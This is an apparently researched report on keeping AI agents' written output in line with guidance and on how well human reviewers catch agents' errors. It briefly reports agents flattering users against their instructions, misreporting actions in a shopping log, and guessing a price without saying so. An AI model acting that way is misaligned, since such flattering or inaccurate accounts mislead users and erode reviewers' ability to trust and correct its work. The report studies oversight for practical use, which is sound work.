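Sonnet's result with 10 rules implies a p of about 0.994, which would still give 77% with 40 rules. The actual result with 40 rules was 23.8%, which implies a p of about 0.965. Adding rules therefore also made the model worse at following each individual rule, even though the added rules were easier on average than the first ten.

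Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found a similar pattern with smaller sets of rules. Models followed individual instructions fairly reliably, but they followed all of them together less and less often as the number of instructions grew. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews several such tests. In one, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the long instructions used in real agent products. In another, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

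A customer email rarely has to satisfy 80 rules at once, and Eliav did not test the strongest models. Making a guide longer may also have little effect on whether an agent follows any single rule in it. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither the length of a coding agent's instruction file nor a rule's position in it changed compliance. Zhou and colleagues found that showing models only the relevant preferences did not improve compliance (54.0%, against 55.0% when they saw all 29). Compliance rose to 70.1% when each rule came with a description of when it applied and how to check it, and the system used those checks while the agent worked.

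Rules about manner are harder to check. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared a career-advice agent's conversations with its instructions. The agent kept to its limit on reply length. It was also told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. The finding still matters for brand voice, because a reviewer can't tell from a cheerful reply alone that the style guide required a dry one.

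### Tacit knowledge

Some knowledge is hard to write down. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Medical students struggle for weeks to make out the shapes in a lung X-ray. Their teachers can show them examples, but each student has to work out for themselves something the teacher could not tell them.

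Polanyi also made a stronger claim, that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". In his example, someone who has memorised a driving manual but never seen a car still has to work out which objects the words refer to and how the instructions feel in practice before they can drive. On this view, every written rule depends on unwritten knowledge of how to apply it. The supplier's style guide can ask for a plain and rather dry tone, but the agent still has to recognise when that tone becomes rude.

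This argument is about the limits of rules, not of what an agent can learn. Polanyi's students learned to read X-rays from examples and practice, and language models also learn from examples. The difficulty for a company is getting good examples from the people who have the knowledge.

### Standards that reviewers discover while reading

People may also not know what they want until they see a draft. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people with programming experience use a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's output. The model picked out names of people, companies and other entities from social media posts. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new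 kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. The paper calls this criteria drift.

Later work has found people adding criteria in the same way. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a person scoring medical cases had a criterion for blood loss and, after reading some cases, added one for the patient's age, because losing blood is more serious for a child. This was a sensible change, and they might not have thought of it even in a longer planning meeting.

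Other changes to standards are more doubtful. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, then decided after seeing the model's output that it was enough if most were. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are improvements or reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. Standards can also shift when the text stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate the same research idea twice, on separate occasions, to measure how far their standards had moved.

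A company that writes down each new standard may therefore record a reviewer's fatigue along with their insight. The supplier's reviewer may stop objecting to exclamation marks after reading fifty emails full of them. It would help to keep a few old drafts with agreed verdicts and have the reviewer judge them again from time to time. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants suggested that everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which is sensible advice for anyone writing a style guide.

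Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria for judging outputs ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions, as new cases do in a court. If they are right, guidance written before the agent starts work will always need additions, and the reviewer's corrections are the natural source of them.

### Turning an edit into a rule

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes PRELUDE, a framework for learning from corrections automatically. An agent drafts a text, a user edits it, and the agent tries to infer the preference behind the edit. The aim is to minimise the total amount of editing, measured as the number of small units of text that the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

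The CIPHER method stores each inferred preference with the situation in which it arose. For a new draft, it finds the most similar past situations and applies the preferences stored with them. In 200 rounds with a simulated user, it reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing.

A company can follow similar steps with its reviewers. The first is to record, for each edit, the agent's draft, the version sent, the customer, the recipient and the kind of message. A file of only corrected text is of little use because nobody can tell later which customer each correction was for.

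The next step is to infer the reason for an edit, which the edit alone may not reveal. CIPHER's inferred preferences were closer to the right one than to those for other kinds of document in at most 57% of rounds for summaries and 49% for emails, compared with 20% and 25% by chance. Asking the reviewer for a brief explanation is easy by comparison. Some edits offer nothing to learn, and *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) suggests making a rule only if an engineer judges that the mistake would plausibly recur in a different context.

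Then somebody has to decide the rule's scope. Suppose that 20 of the supplier's 200 drafts this week announce a price change, and that one of them is addressed to the buyer who wants a phone call first. The account manager deletes the paragraph about the price and writes, "I'll ring you this afternoon." At least three rules would explain this edit. If the agent obeyed each one perfectly, the next 20 such drafts would turn out as follows:

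| Rule inferred from the edit | Result for the next 20 drafts | Faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the price out of this one email | The buyer again reads about the price before anyone calls | 1 |
| Never announce a price change by email | The other 19 customers get no written notice | 19 |
| Phone this buyer before writing about a price change | Every customer hears in the right way | 0 |

The second rule turns one faulty draft into 19. The account manager would think it had worked, because their own customer is now happy. The other reviewers would have to notice that something is missing from a polite email, which is harder than spotting an error.

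Gao and colleagues' experiment shows the same danger. Two of the methods they compared learned a single preference from past edits and applied it to every kind of document. This reduced editing somewhat for emails, but for summaries the simulated user had to edit 20% more with one method and 35% more with the other than with an agent that learned nothing. The user was a language model given deliberately contrasting tastes, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and storytelling for news, so the effect may differ in size in a real company.

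Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, handles uncertain scope more cautiously. It extracts the requested behaviour along with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares these with existing rules. If the scope remains unclear, it leaves the rule inactive. The supplier could similarly ask the account manager whether a rule applies to one buyer, one customer or everyone.

An organisation should test a new rule on old cases before adopting it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model drafts a rule and software reports which past decisions it would change. If the rule were "never announce a price change by email", a test on last quarter's emails would show that it changes every written price notice, including those that customers accepted without complaint. The test set needs both cases that the rule should affect and cases that it shouldn't. TellOnce generates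 examples of both kinds, and a second call to a model has to label them correctly before an automatic check goes live.

An agent can still break rules it has learned. In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce violated a preference in 39.2% of rounds on one benchmark, down from 100% with no memory of earlier corrections. On travel planning, the rate fell from 56.2% to 12.6%.

### Keeping guidance current

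Guidance becomes less useful if rules are added but never removed. In Context2Agent Bench's simulated airline, agents that had every rule they needed resolved about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three when they also had six or more outdated versions. A few outdated versions did little harm. On one hotel-refund ticket, for example, agents with three or four passed all 14 attempts. The comparison was not controlled, so tickets whose rules had been revised many times may simply have been harder.

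Overwriting an old rule seems better than adding a correction beside it. Some of the airline's agents searched the original documents, where old policies remained next to new ones. They resolved 56% of tickets that depended on new rules but only 45% of those that depended on changed rules. Agents with the same search tools and a set of rewritten notes resolved 57% and 51%. But whoever rewrites the notes can miss a change. One builder filtered documents by modification date to find updates and overlooked the newly added files, and its agent's results dropped sharply.

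As rules accumulate, they also start to overlap. *ValiAssist* (2026), a study of instructors who check AI-written feedback on student programs, identifies redundant and contradictory criteria as a problem that tools for this work need to handle. *SCOPE* (2025) uses a model to search an agent's guidelines for rules that conflict, are worth merging, or are already covered by a more general rule. It treats a specific rule as covered only if following the general rule always means following the specific one.

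This test is useful for account-specific rules because most of them fail it. An agent can obey "confirm every price change in writing" without phoning the buyer first, so the supplier needs to keep both rules. Merging them into "communicate price changes clearly" would bring back the original error.

Some rules expire without anyone changing a policy. The phone call is one buyer's preference, and it may no longer apply when that buyer leaves. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, which prevents requirements from being lost by accident but would keep this rule in force until somebody remembered to retract it. The supplier could record the reason and the buyer's name with the rule, and have the customer database prompt the account manager to reconsider it when the contact changes.

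## How do reviewers check drafts?

Written guidance, however good, leaves some errors for the reviewer to find. Researchers have written a lot about how people should oversee AI, but much less about what reviewers actually do. The best descriptions come from software developers and clinicians who answer patients' messages.

### How developers oversee coding agents

In July and August 2025, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), they sorted what they heard into four forms of oversight.

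In a priori control, the developer sets limits before giving the agent a task. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of instructions about the project. Others accepted the default settings. In co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on an approach before the agent starts. Participants broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and one sometimes wrote the most important lines by hand. They hoped this preparation would leave less to repair later.

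Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. Post hoc review means checking the agent's output after it finishes. Developers often do this review before they merge the code, so it can serve as approval before release.

Participants talked most about post hoc review and rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and a developer could wait and read the result. Stepping in also did not help much. One developer found that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

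How closely developers read the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem, it might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review all of it again. AI models can make unintended changes to prose too. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India revised AI-written answers to questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by telling the model what to change. When one surgeon told it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped the surgeons notice such mistakes. The packaging supplier could also highlight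 the differences between two versions of an email for its reviewers, as long as the comparison includes the recipients and attachments.

### Four shortcuts

Reviewing an agent's code is slow. There is a lot of it, and one participant compared reading it to reading somebody else's handwriting. The developers had therefore adopted four shortcuts.

Some reviewers checked the agent's plan instead of its code. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong, and did not care how the agent carried it out. The risk is that the agent departs from the plan. At the packaging supplier, a reviewer might approve "send the delivery notice and copy in the plant manager" and never check whom the agent actually copied in.

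Many reviewers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, but several participants pointed out that tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The agent sometimes writes the tests too. At the supplier, software can confirm that an order number exists, but not that anyone has phoned the buyer.

Participants also skimmed function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Skimming can reveal something that looks out of place, but it can easily miss a plausible error or a missing sentence. The agent's summary or diagram may also repeat the mistake that the reviewer is trying to find.

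Finally, developers trusted the agent on unfamiliar work. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers matched, although two agents can make the same mistake. This shortcut is risky because reviewers are less able to notice errors in unfamiliar work. At the supplier, the person most likely to take it is a colleague covering for an account manager on holiday.

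Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there was too much work for anyone to read in full. They did not measure how many errors each shortcut let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most participants were experienced and had generous access to AI tools. The four categories came partly from the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after an agent's work. Live monitoring may matter more now that some agents work for days at a time.

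### How clinicians edit replies to patients

Replies to patients are closer to ordinary business correspondence. In several hospitals, the patient record system shows clinicians an AI-written draft beside each incoming message, and they can start from the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians have mostly written their own replies to patients instead of using AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in working clinics. All seven used OpenAI's GPT-4, and average use of the drafts was no higher than 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of such drafts. It also found low use in practice, and clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

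A single figure for how often staff use drafts can mislead. Staff at one American health system used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%), according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) found that use at a New York hospital rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved its prompts. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had many drafts to ignore as well as some to check.

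Reviewers who start from a draft may still keep little of it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, examined 919 replies by clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only 227 replies, a quarter, matched at least 10% of its wording.

One way reviewers check drafts is by choosing which to discard. Chen, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI system to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, while those they discarded averaged 0.69. Incomplete answers, another patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting were less common in the drafts they used. These errors are fairly conspicuous, so the result does not show that clinicians would notice subtler ones.

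### What clinicians changed and what they left

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the surgeons removed unnecessary detail 63 times, added missing or local information 43 times, corrected the content 27 times and reworded for clarity nine times. One draft told patients not to eat for six hours before surgery. That suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two hours. Other drafts gave prices in dollars instead of rupees. Many of the errors were context-dependent, meaning the answer would have been acceptable in another hospital or country.

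*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows some drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. One physician kept a draft's good wishes about a holiday and a trip to Thailand almost word for word, but replaced its offer to prescribe a higher dose with a concern about side effects and a question about what the patient thought. The draft also said that the physician would check the patient's records to see whether more tests were necessary. The physician checked them and wrote that none seemed necessary.

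Nurses revising AI-written explanations for bladder cancer patients spent much of their effort on what the drafts lacked. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* (2026), the language needed simplifying in 63 of 188 cases. In 39, the draft gave too little advice on when to seek further help, and in 26 it omitted a warning about dangerous symptoms.

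Reviewers also leave errors alone. Sharma's surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues treat this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing evidence against it. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been written, still rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate and complete than those written from scratch. For the packaging supplier, the habit is more worrying than the individual answer, because a reviewer with the same habit could approve an email announcing a price rise to a buyer who wanted a phone call.

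Some reviewers edit much more than others. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that some physicians changed an average of 1.9% of the words in AI-written notes of medical appointments, while others changed as much as 69.3%. Taste may explain part of the difference. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best AI drafts would save a clinician about a quarter of the editing, roughly the same as a draft by another clinician. They based this estimate on comparing texts, not on watching anyone edit.

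A nurse supervisor at the hospital group UW Health described a more deliberate routine to TechTarget, a trade publication. She decides whether each recommendation in the draft is appropriate, then opens the patient's chart and adds details of the diagnosis and medical history. Her clinic gives the tool only to nurses who have worked there for several years, so that the drafts do not sway newer colleagues. The developers, by contrast, tended to trust an agent in areas they did not know well.

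### Whether editing saves time

Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that drafts save clinicians time. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, physicians with access to drafts took 21.8% longer to read messages and wrote replies 17.9% longer, with no significant change in the time they spent replying. Dutch clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page, but took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without it. Mandal and colleagues found that answering a message took 6.76% less time.

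Clinicians may value drafts even when they don't save time. A Stanford pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading or writing time, but participants reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. This may be because editing a draft is less tiring than writing a reply.

The eye surgeons took 28 seconds per answer with an editable draft and 52 seconds without one. But they took 50 seconds when they edited the draft, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. If the packaging supplier rewards its reviewers for speed, it will mostly be rewarding them for not editing. That is fine when the drafts are sound, but the supplier can't tell from the times whether they are.

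Most of the live studies used GPT-4, which is several generations old, and newer models may write drafts that need fewer changes. Clinicians also have professional training and a chart to consult, while many reviewers of business email have only the message in front of them.

### Scorecards in contact centres

Contact centres, which handle customers' calls, chats and emails, review conversations more formally. A reviewer scores each one against a list of questions, and the centre uses the results to coach its staff. The software company Calabrio now offers scorecard templates for both people and AI (*Omni Agent Quality Scorecard Templates*, 2026). Another vendor, Kaizo, says most centres review under 5% of conversations by hand. It adds that outsourcing companies also use the scores to prove the quality of their work to each client.

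The outsourcing company 1Point1 advises centres to sort the questions into three to five categories and to keep the total below about 20 to 25, because longer lists encourage nitpicking. In an example in its *6 Contact Center Quality Assurance Best Practices*, solving the customer's problem counts for 50% of the score, and empathy and taking responsibility count for 30%. A single critical error, such as a serious breach of data security, can fail the whole conversation.

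The packaging supplier would need that last rule. Suppose its scorecard gives 50 points for dealing with the customer's request, 30 for tone and 20 for following procedure. A polite email gives the correct new price to the buyer who wanted a phone call. The reviewer takes off 10 points for procedure, so the email scores 90 out of 100 even though it makes the buyer furious. If breaking an account-specific rule counts as a critical error, the email fails.

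The reviewer still has to know the rule. CX Foundation (2026), an industry website, calls compliance "the simple part" of reviewing conversations, because the reviewer only has to ask whether the agent followed regulations and critical policies. This check is simple when the rule applies to every customer and appears on the scorecard. For rules that differ between customers, the supplier's scorecard would have to refer the reviewer to each customer's notes. This advice comes mainly from companies that sell contact-centre services or software, and it covers what reviewers should score, not how many errors they find.

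### Checking one draft in order

Suppose that the packaging supplier's buyer emails to ask when order 4502 will arrive, whether the driver can come before noon, and whether the supplier can change the delivery point to the rear gate. The agent addresses this reply to the buyer alone:

> Thank you for your patience! Order 4502 (1,200 cartons) will reach you on Thursday. It's late because we had to fit in a large order for another bottler in your area, so we'll take 5% off your invoice. I've changed the delivery point to the rear gate, as you asked. From next month, the price per carton will rise from 84 to 88 cents. We value your partnership!

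The email reads smoothly but contains eight errors. A reviewer who has only the text can see that the tone is too effusive for this supplier, and may question the remark about the other bottler. To find the other six errors, the reviewer needs to compare the draft with the order system, the carrier's booking, the customer's notes, the record of approvals and the buyer's original message.

The following order is a reasoned procedure. The studies of developers and clinicians support parts of it, but none tested it against another order.

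The reviewer first checks the facts against the order system and the carrier's booking, rather than relying on the agent's summary. The order number, quantity and new price are right, but the carrier has booked Friday, not Thursday, and the order system still shows the front gate because it rejected the agent's change. The reviewer corrects the record as well as the email. Facts come first because they determine what kind of message this is, and so which rules apply. This email is both a delivery notice and a price change announcement.

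Reviewers also check a draft against the rules for its recipient and account. In this case, the customer's notes contain two rules, about delivery notices and price changes, and the draft breaks both. The reviewer copies in the plant manager, deletes the sentence about the price and asks the account manager to phone the buyer about it.

Reviewers check that someone with the authority to make an offer has approved it. For example, a draft email might offer a customer a 5% discount for a late delivery. The discount sounds reasonable, and the sales manager might well agree to it, but the reviewer finds no approval from her and takes the offer out. If the reviewer thinks the customer deserves a discount, the reviewer asks her before the email goes out.

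**Confidential information.** The explanation for the delay reveals another customer's business, so it has to be cut. The reviewer does this check after checking the recipients because it depends on who will read the email. If the sales manager had approved the discount, the reviewer would now have to consider whether the plant manager should see it.

To check for omissions, the reviewer rereads the buyer's message and lists what the buyer asked for: the day, delivery before noon and the rear gate. The agent's draft doesn't mention noon, so the reviewer rings the carrier, which confirms that the driver can be there by eleven.

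Omissions need a separate check. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that to catch one, the reviewer has to recognise something that is absent. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small AI models without special training or prompts did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from that research, in which a woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft would have prompted that question. It may help reviewers to list what a reply should cover before they read the draft, since one surgeon in Sharma's study felt that AI-written answers "can manipulate our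 thinking".

**Voice.** Only now does the reviewer remove the effusive opening and closing. Doing this earlier would have meant polishing sentences about the discount and the price that were about to disappear. It would also have made the email feel finished while most of its errors remained. The reply now reads:

> Order 4502 (1,200 cartons) will arrive at your rear gate on Friday before noon. We're sorry it's late.

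After editing a draft email, the reviewer reads all of it again, including the recipient list, because the edits can introduce errors. If the agent made the changes, the reviewer should also compare the two versions, in case the agent has restored something that was meant to be removed, such as a price.

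## How many errors do reviewers catch?

When researchers planted errors in work for people to review, the average catch rate was usually between about 40% and 55%. Reviewers can do much better than this. Professional transcriptionists correcting dictated medical notes removed about nine in ten of the serious errors. A reviewer who compared every draft with the order system, the customer's notes and the record of approvals would probably also catch most errors.

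### Managers checking budgets and job descriptions

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to ordinary office work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) asked managers to check five documents with planted errors and sign off on them. Human resources managers received job descriptions, and finance managers received budget documents. The managers had 20 minutes and could highlight, flag or comment on anything that looked wrong. Of the 1,261 managers who answered an initial survey, 857 took part in the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check.

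The researchers varied only what they told managers about who wrote the documents. One group read that they had produced the documents with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee that had reported to them for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The remaining managers read a similar description of Alex, a human employee.

Wiles and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, to measure how well the managers checked. Recall is the catch rate, and precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that are correct, so every false alarm lowers precision.

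F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when recall and precision are both high. The packaging supplier's reviewer who finds 12 of 20 errors and alters 9 sound drafts has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 12 out of 21, or 0.57, which gives an F1 score of 0.59. A reviewer who rejected all 200 drafts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, and would score 0.18.

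Managers in the AI-tool group had a mean F1 score of 0.48. On average they caught 41% of the errors, and 70% of their objections were correct. (Those two averages would give an F1 score of 0.52. The actual mean is lower because the researchers scored each manager separately and then averaged the scores.)

At the supplier, reviewers with a 41% catch rate would stop about 8 of the week's 20 errors, release the other 12 and raise three or four false alarms. The managers in the experiment all had at least two years' professional experience and reviewed similar documents at least quarterly. But they worked under time pressure for an imaginary company, and they may check more carefully when their own budget is at stake. They also didn't have years of knowledge of the company's customers and habits, so the experiment is better evidence about errors visible in the document itself than about breaches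 of account-specific rules.

### Calling the agent an employee

Across all the managers, the AI-employee label made no significant difference to any main outcome. The mean F1 score was 0.003 lower than with the AI-tool label, and the margin of error makes an average fall of more than about 0.04 unlikely.

The results looked different among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, as 23% of those surveyed reported.

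| Measure | AI-tool group in firms with agents on the chart | Change with AI-employee label in those firms | Change among all managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Catch rate | 37% | −7 points | 0 points |
| Asked for further review | 50% | +22 points | +3 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51% | −9 points | −2 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +3 points |

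The figures for further review come from a choice in which managers gained reward tickets if they asked for a second reviewer after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more than half. Nearly everyone asked for a second reviewer when doing so didn't risk losing tickets.

Wiles thinks these managers were passing the work on rather than trusting the AI more. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. But asking for help was often the right choice, because the average manager had caught well under half of the errors. In firms with agents on the organisation chart, labelling the AI an employee made managers' requests for help match their performance more often, by about 17 points. A second review is useful if the second reviewer checks the work, but if that person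 also assumes somebody else is responsible, the two reviews may catch fewer errors than one careful review would.

The shift was only in managers' opinions about who was responsible for the documents. They divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system. ALEX-3 can't lose its job or face a lawsuit, so nobody can enforce any share of responsibility assigned to it. Wiles and colleagues call this gap an accountability wedge. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

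*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary for executives from BCG, whose researchers worked on the study, makes the effect on checking sound more general than it was. It reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, in a study of more than 1,200 managers. More than 1,200 answered the initial survey, but the analysis of the experiment includes 813, and the fall appears only among those whose firms had agents on an organisation chart. The 18% is also a relative change. In the March 2026 draft, the catch rate in these firms fell by 7.1 points from 37%, a relative fall of 19%, while the F1 score fell by 16%. BCG's figure therefore probably refers to the catch rate, perhaps from a later version of the analysis, as HCAMag mentions a July version with a new subtitle.

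The results for firms with agents on the chart come from only part of the sample, so they deserve less weight than results from the whole. If managers from these firms came back at the same rate as the others, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. The label's effect on the F1 score was 0.084 worse in these firms than elsewhere, but the data are compatible with any difference from about 0.01 to 0.16. The evidence is stronger on requests for further review and weaker on responsibility. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance but do not say whether they also registered this way of dividing the managers, which matters because researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find an effect by chance.

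There are some reasons to take the finding seriously. The researchers' explanation was that a job title means little to a manager until the organisation treats it as real. The human-employee label had no similar effect, and they found no similar pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size. But they randomly assigned only the labels, not whether a firm had agents on its organisation chart. Firms that did have them differed in other ways, and the managers from those firms were more junior on average, so something other than the chart may explain why they responded differently to the label.

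The finding is a plausible warning, and the packaging supplier can act on it with little effort, without waiting for another experiment. It can call its agent a tool and name the person responsible for each email.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Programmers checking an agent's code did about as well as the managers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. On the remaining two it had a silent defect: the code passed the check but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

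The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same pattern holds for correspondence, the supplier should choose reviewers who know its customers over those who know its software.

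Most participants who missed a defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory check, but in 23 of these they did only something general, such as rerunning a supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a particular risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, recognised the defect in the other 30, and fixed it in 26 of those. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

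One program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, a reviewer at the packaging supplier who only rereads a price announcement might miss an error that opening the buyer's notes would reveal.

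Participants usually could not tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they dealt with the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so doubling the time for each review would not necessarily help as much as these averages suggest.

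### Answers from a web agent

People also miss errors in work they requested themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could watch it, correct it or try again. Of the completed attempts, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of those calculations, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the actual one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

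Some participants relied on the agent's own account or ignored their doubts. One read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed this, although the agent had added only two. Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The third study measured the catch rate more directly. New participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes for each and could use the web to check. Using a recreation of the agent's ordinary display, they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, and 2 of 24 right ones. These counts are derived from the published averages. The participants knew that their job was to find errors, and several said they would make less effort in everyday life.

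### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers often attribute missed errors to automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and it can affect how someone reads even the first draft. Complacency builds up with experience, as people see that a system usually works and watch it less.

When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps seemed sensible, which fits automation bias. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Sensible steps do make a right answer more likely, but an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong number.

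Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described becoming complacent. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Others deliberately checked less carefully when a task mattered little or a deadline was close, which can be a reasonable use of time. A few did not notice that they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

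Reviewers may become more complacent as agents improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. If the packaging supplier's agent improved from 20 faulty drafts in 200 to 2, a reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would be right 99% of the time.

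The supplier might still be better off. If the agent writes 20 faulty drafts a week and the reviewer catches 60% of them, 8 faulty emails go out. If it writes only 2, no more than 2 go out, even when the reviewer catches nothing. Complacency matters most when the few remaining errors are much more serious than the ones the agent no longer makes.

Errors in a plausible document seem to be hard to find whoever wrote it, so leniency towards machines cannot fully explain the low catch rates. Wiles and colleagues' managers caught almost exactly the same share of errors when they believed that a human employee had written the documents. However, about a quarter of the AI-tool group misidentified the author, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

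### Dictated medical notes

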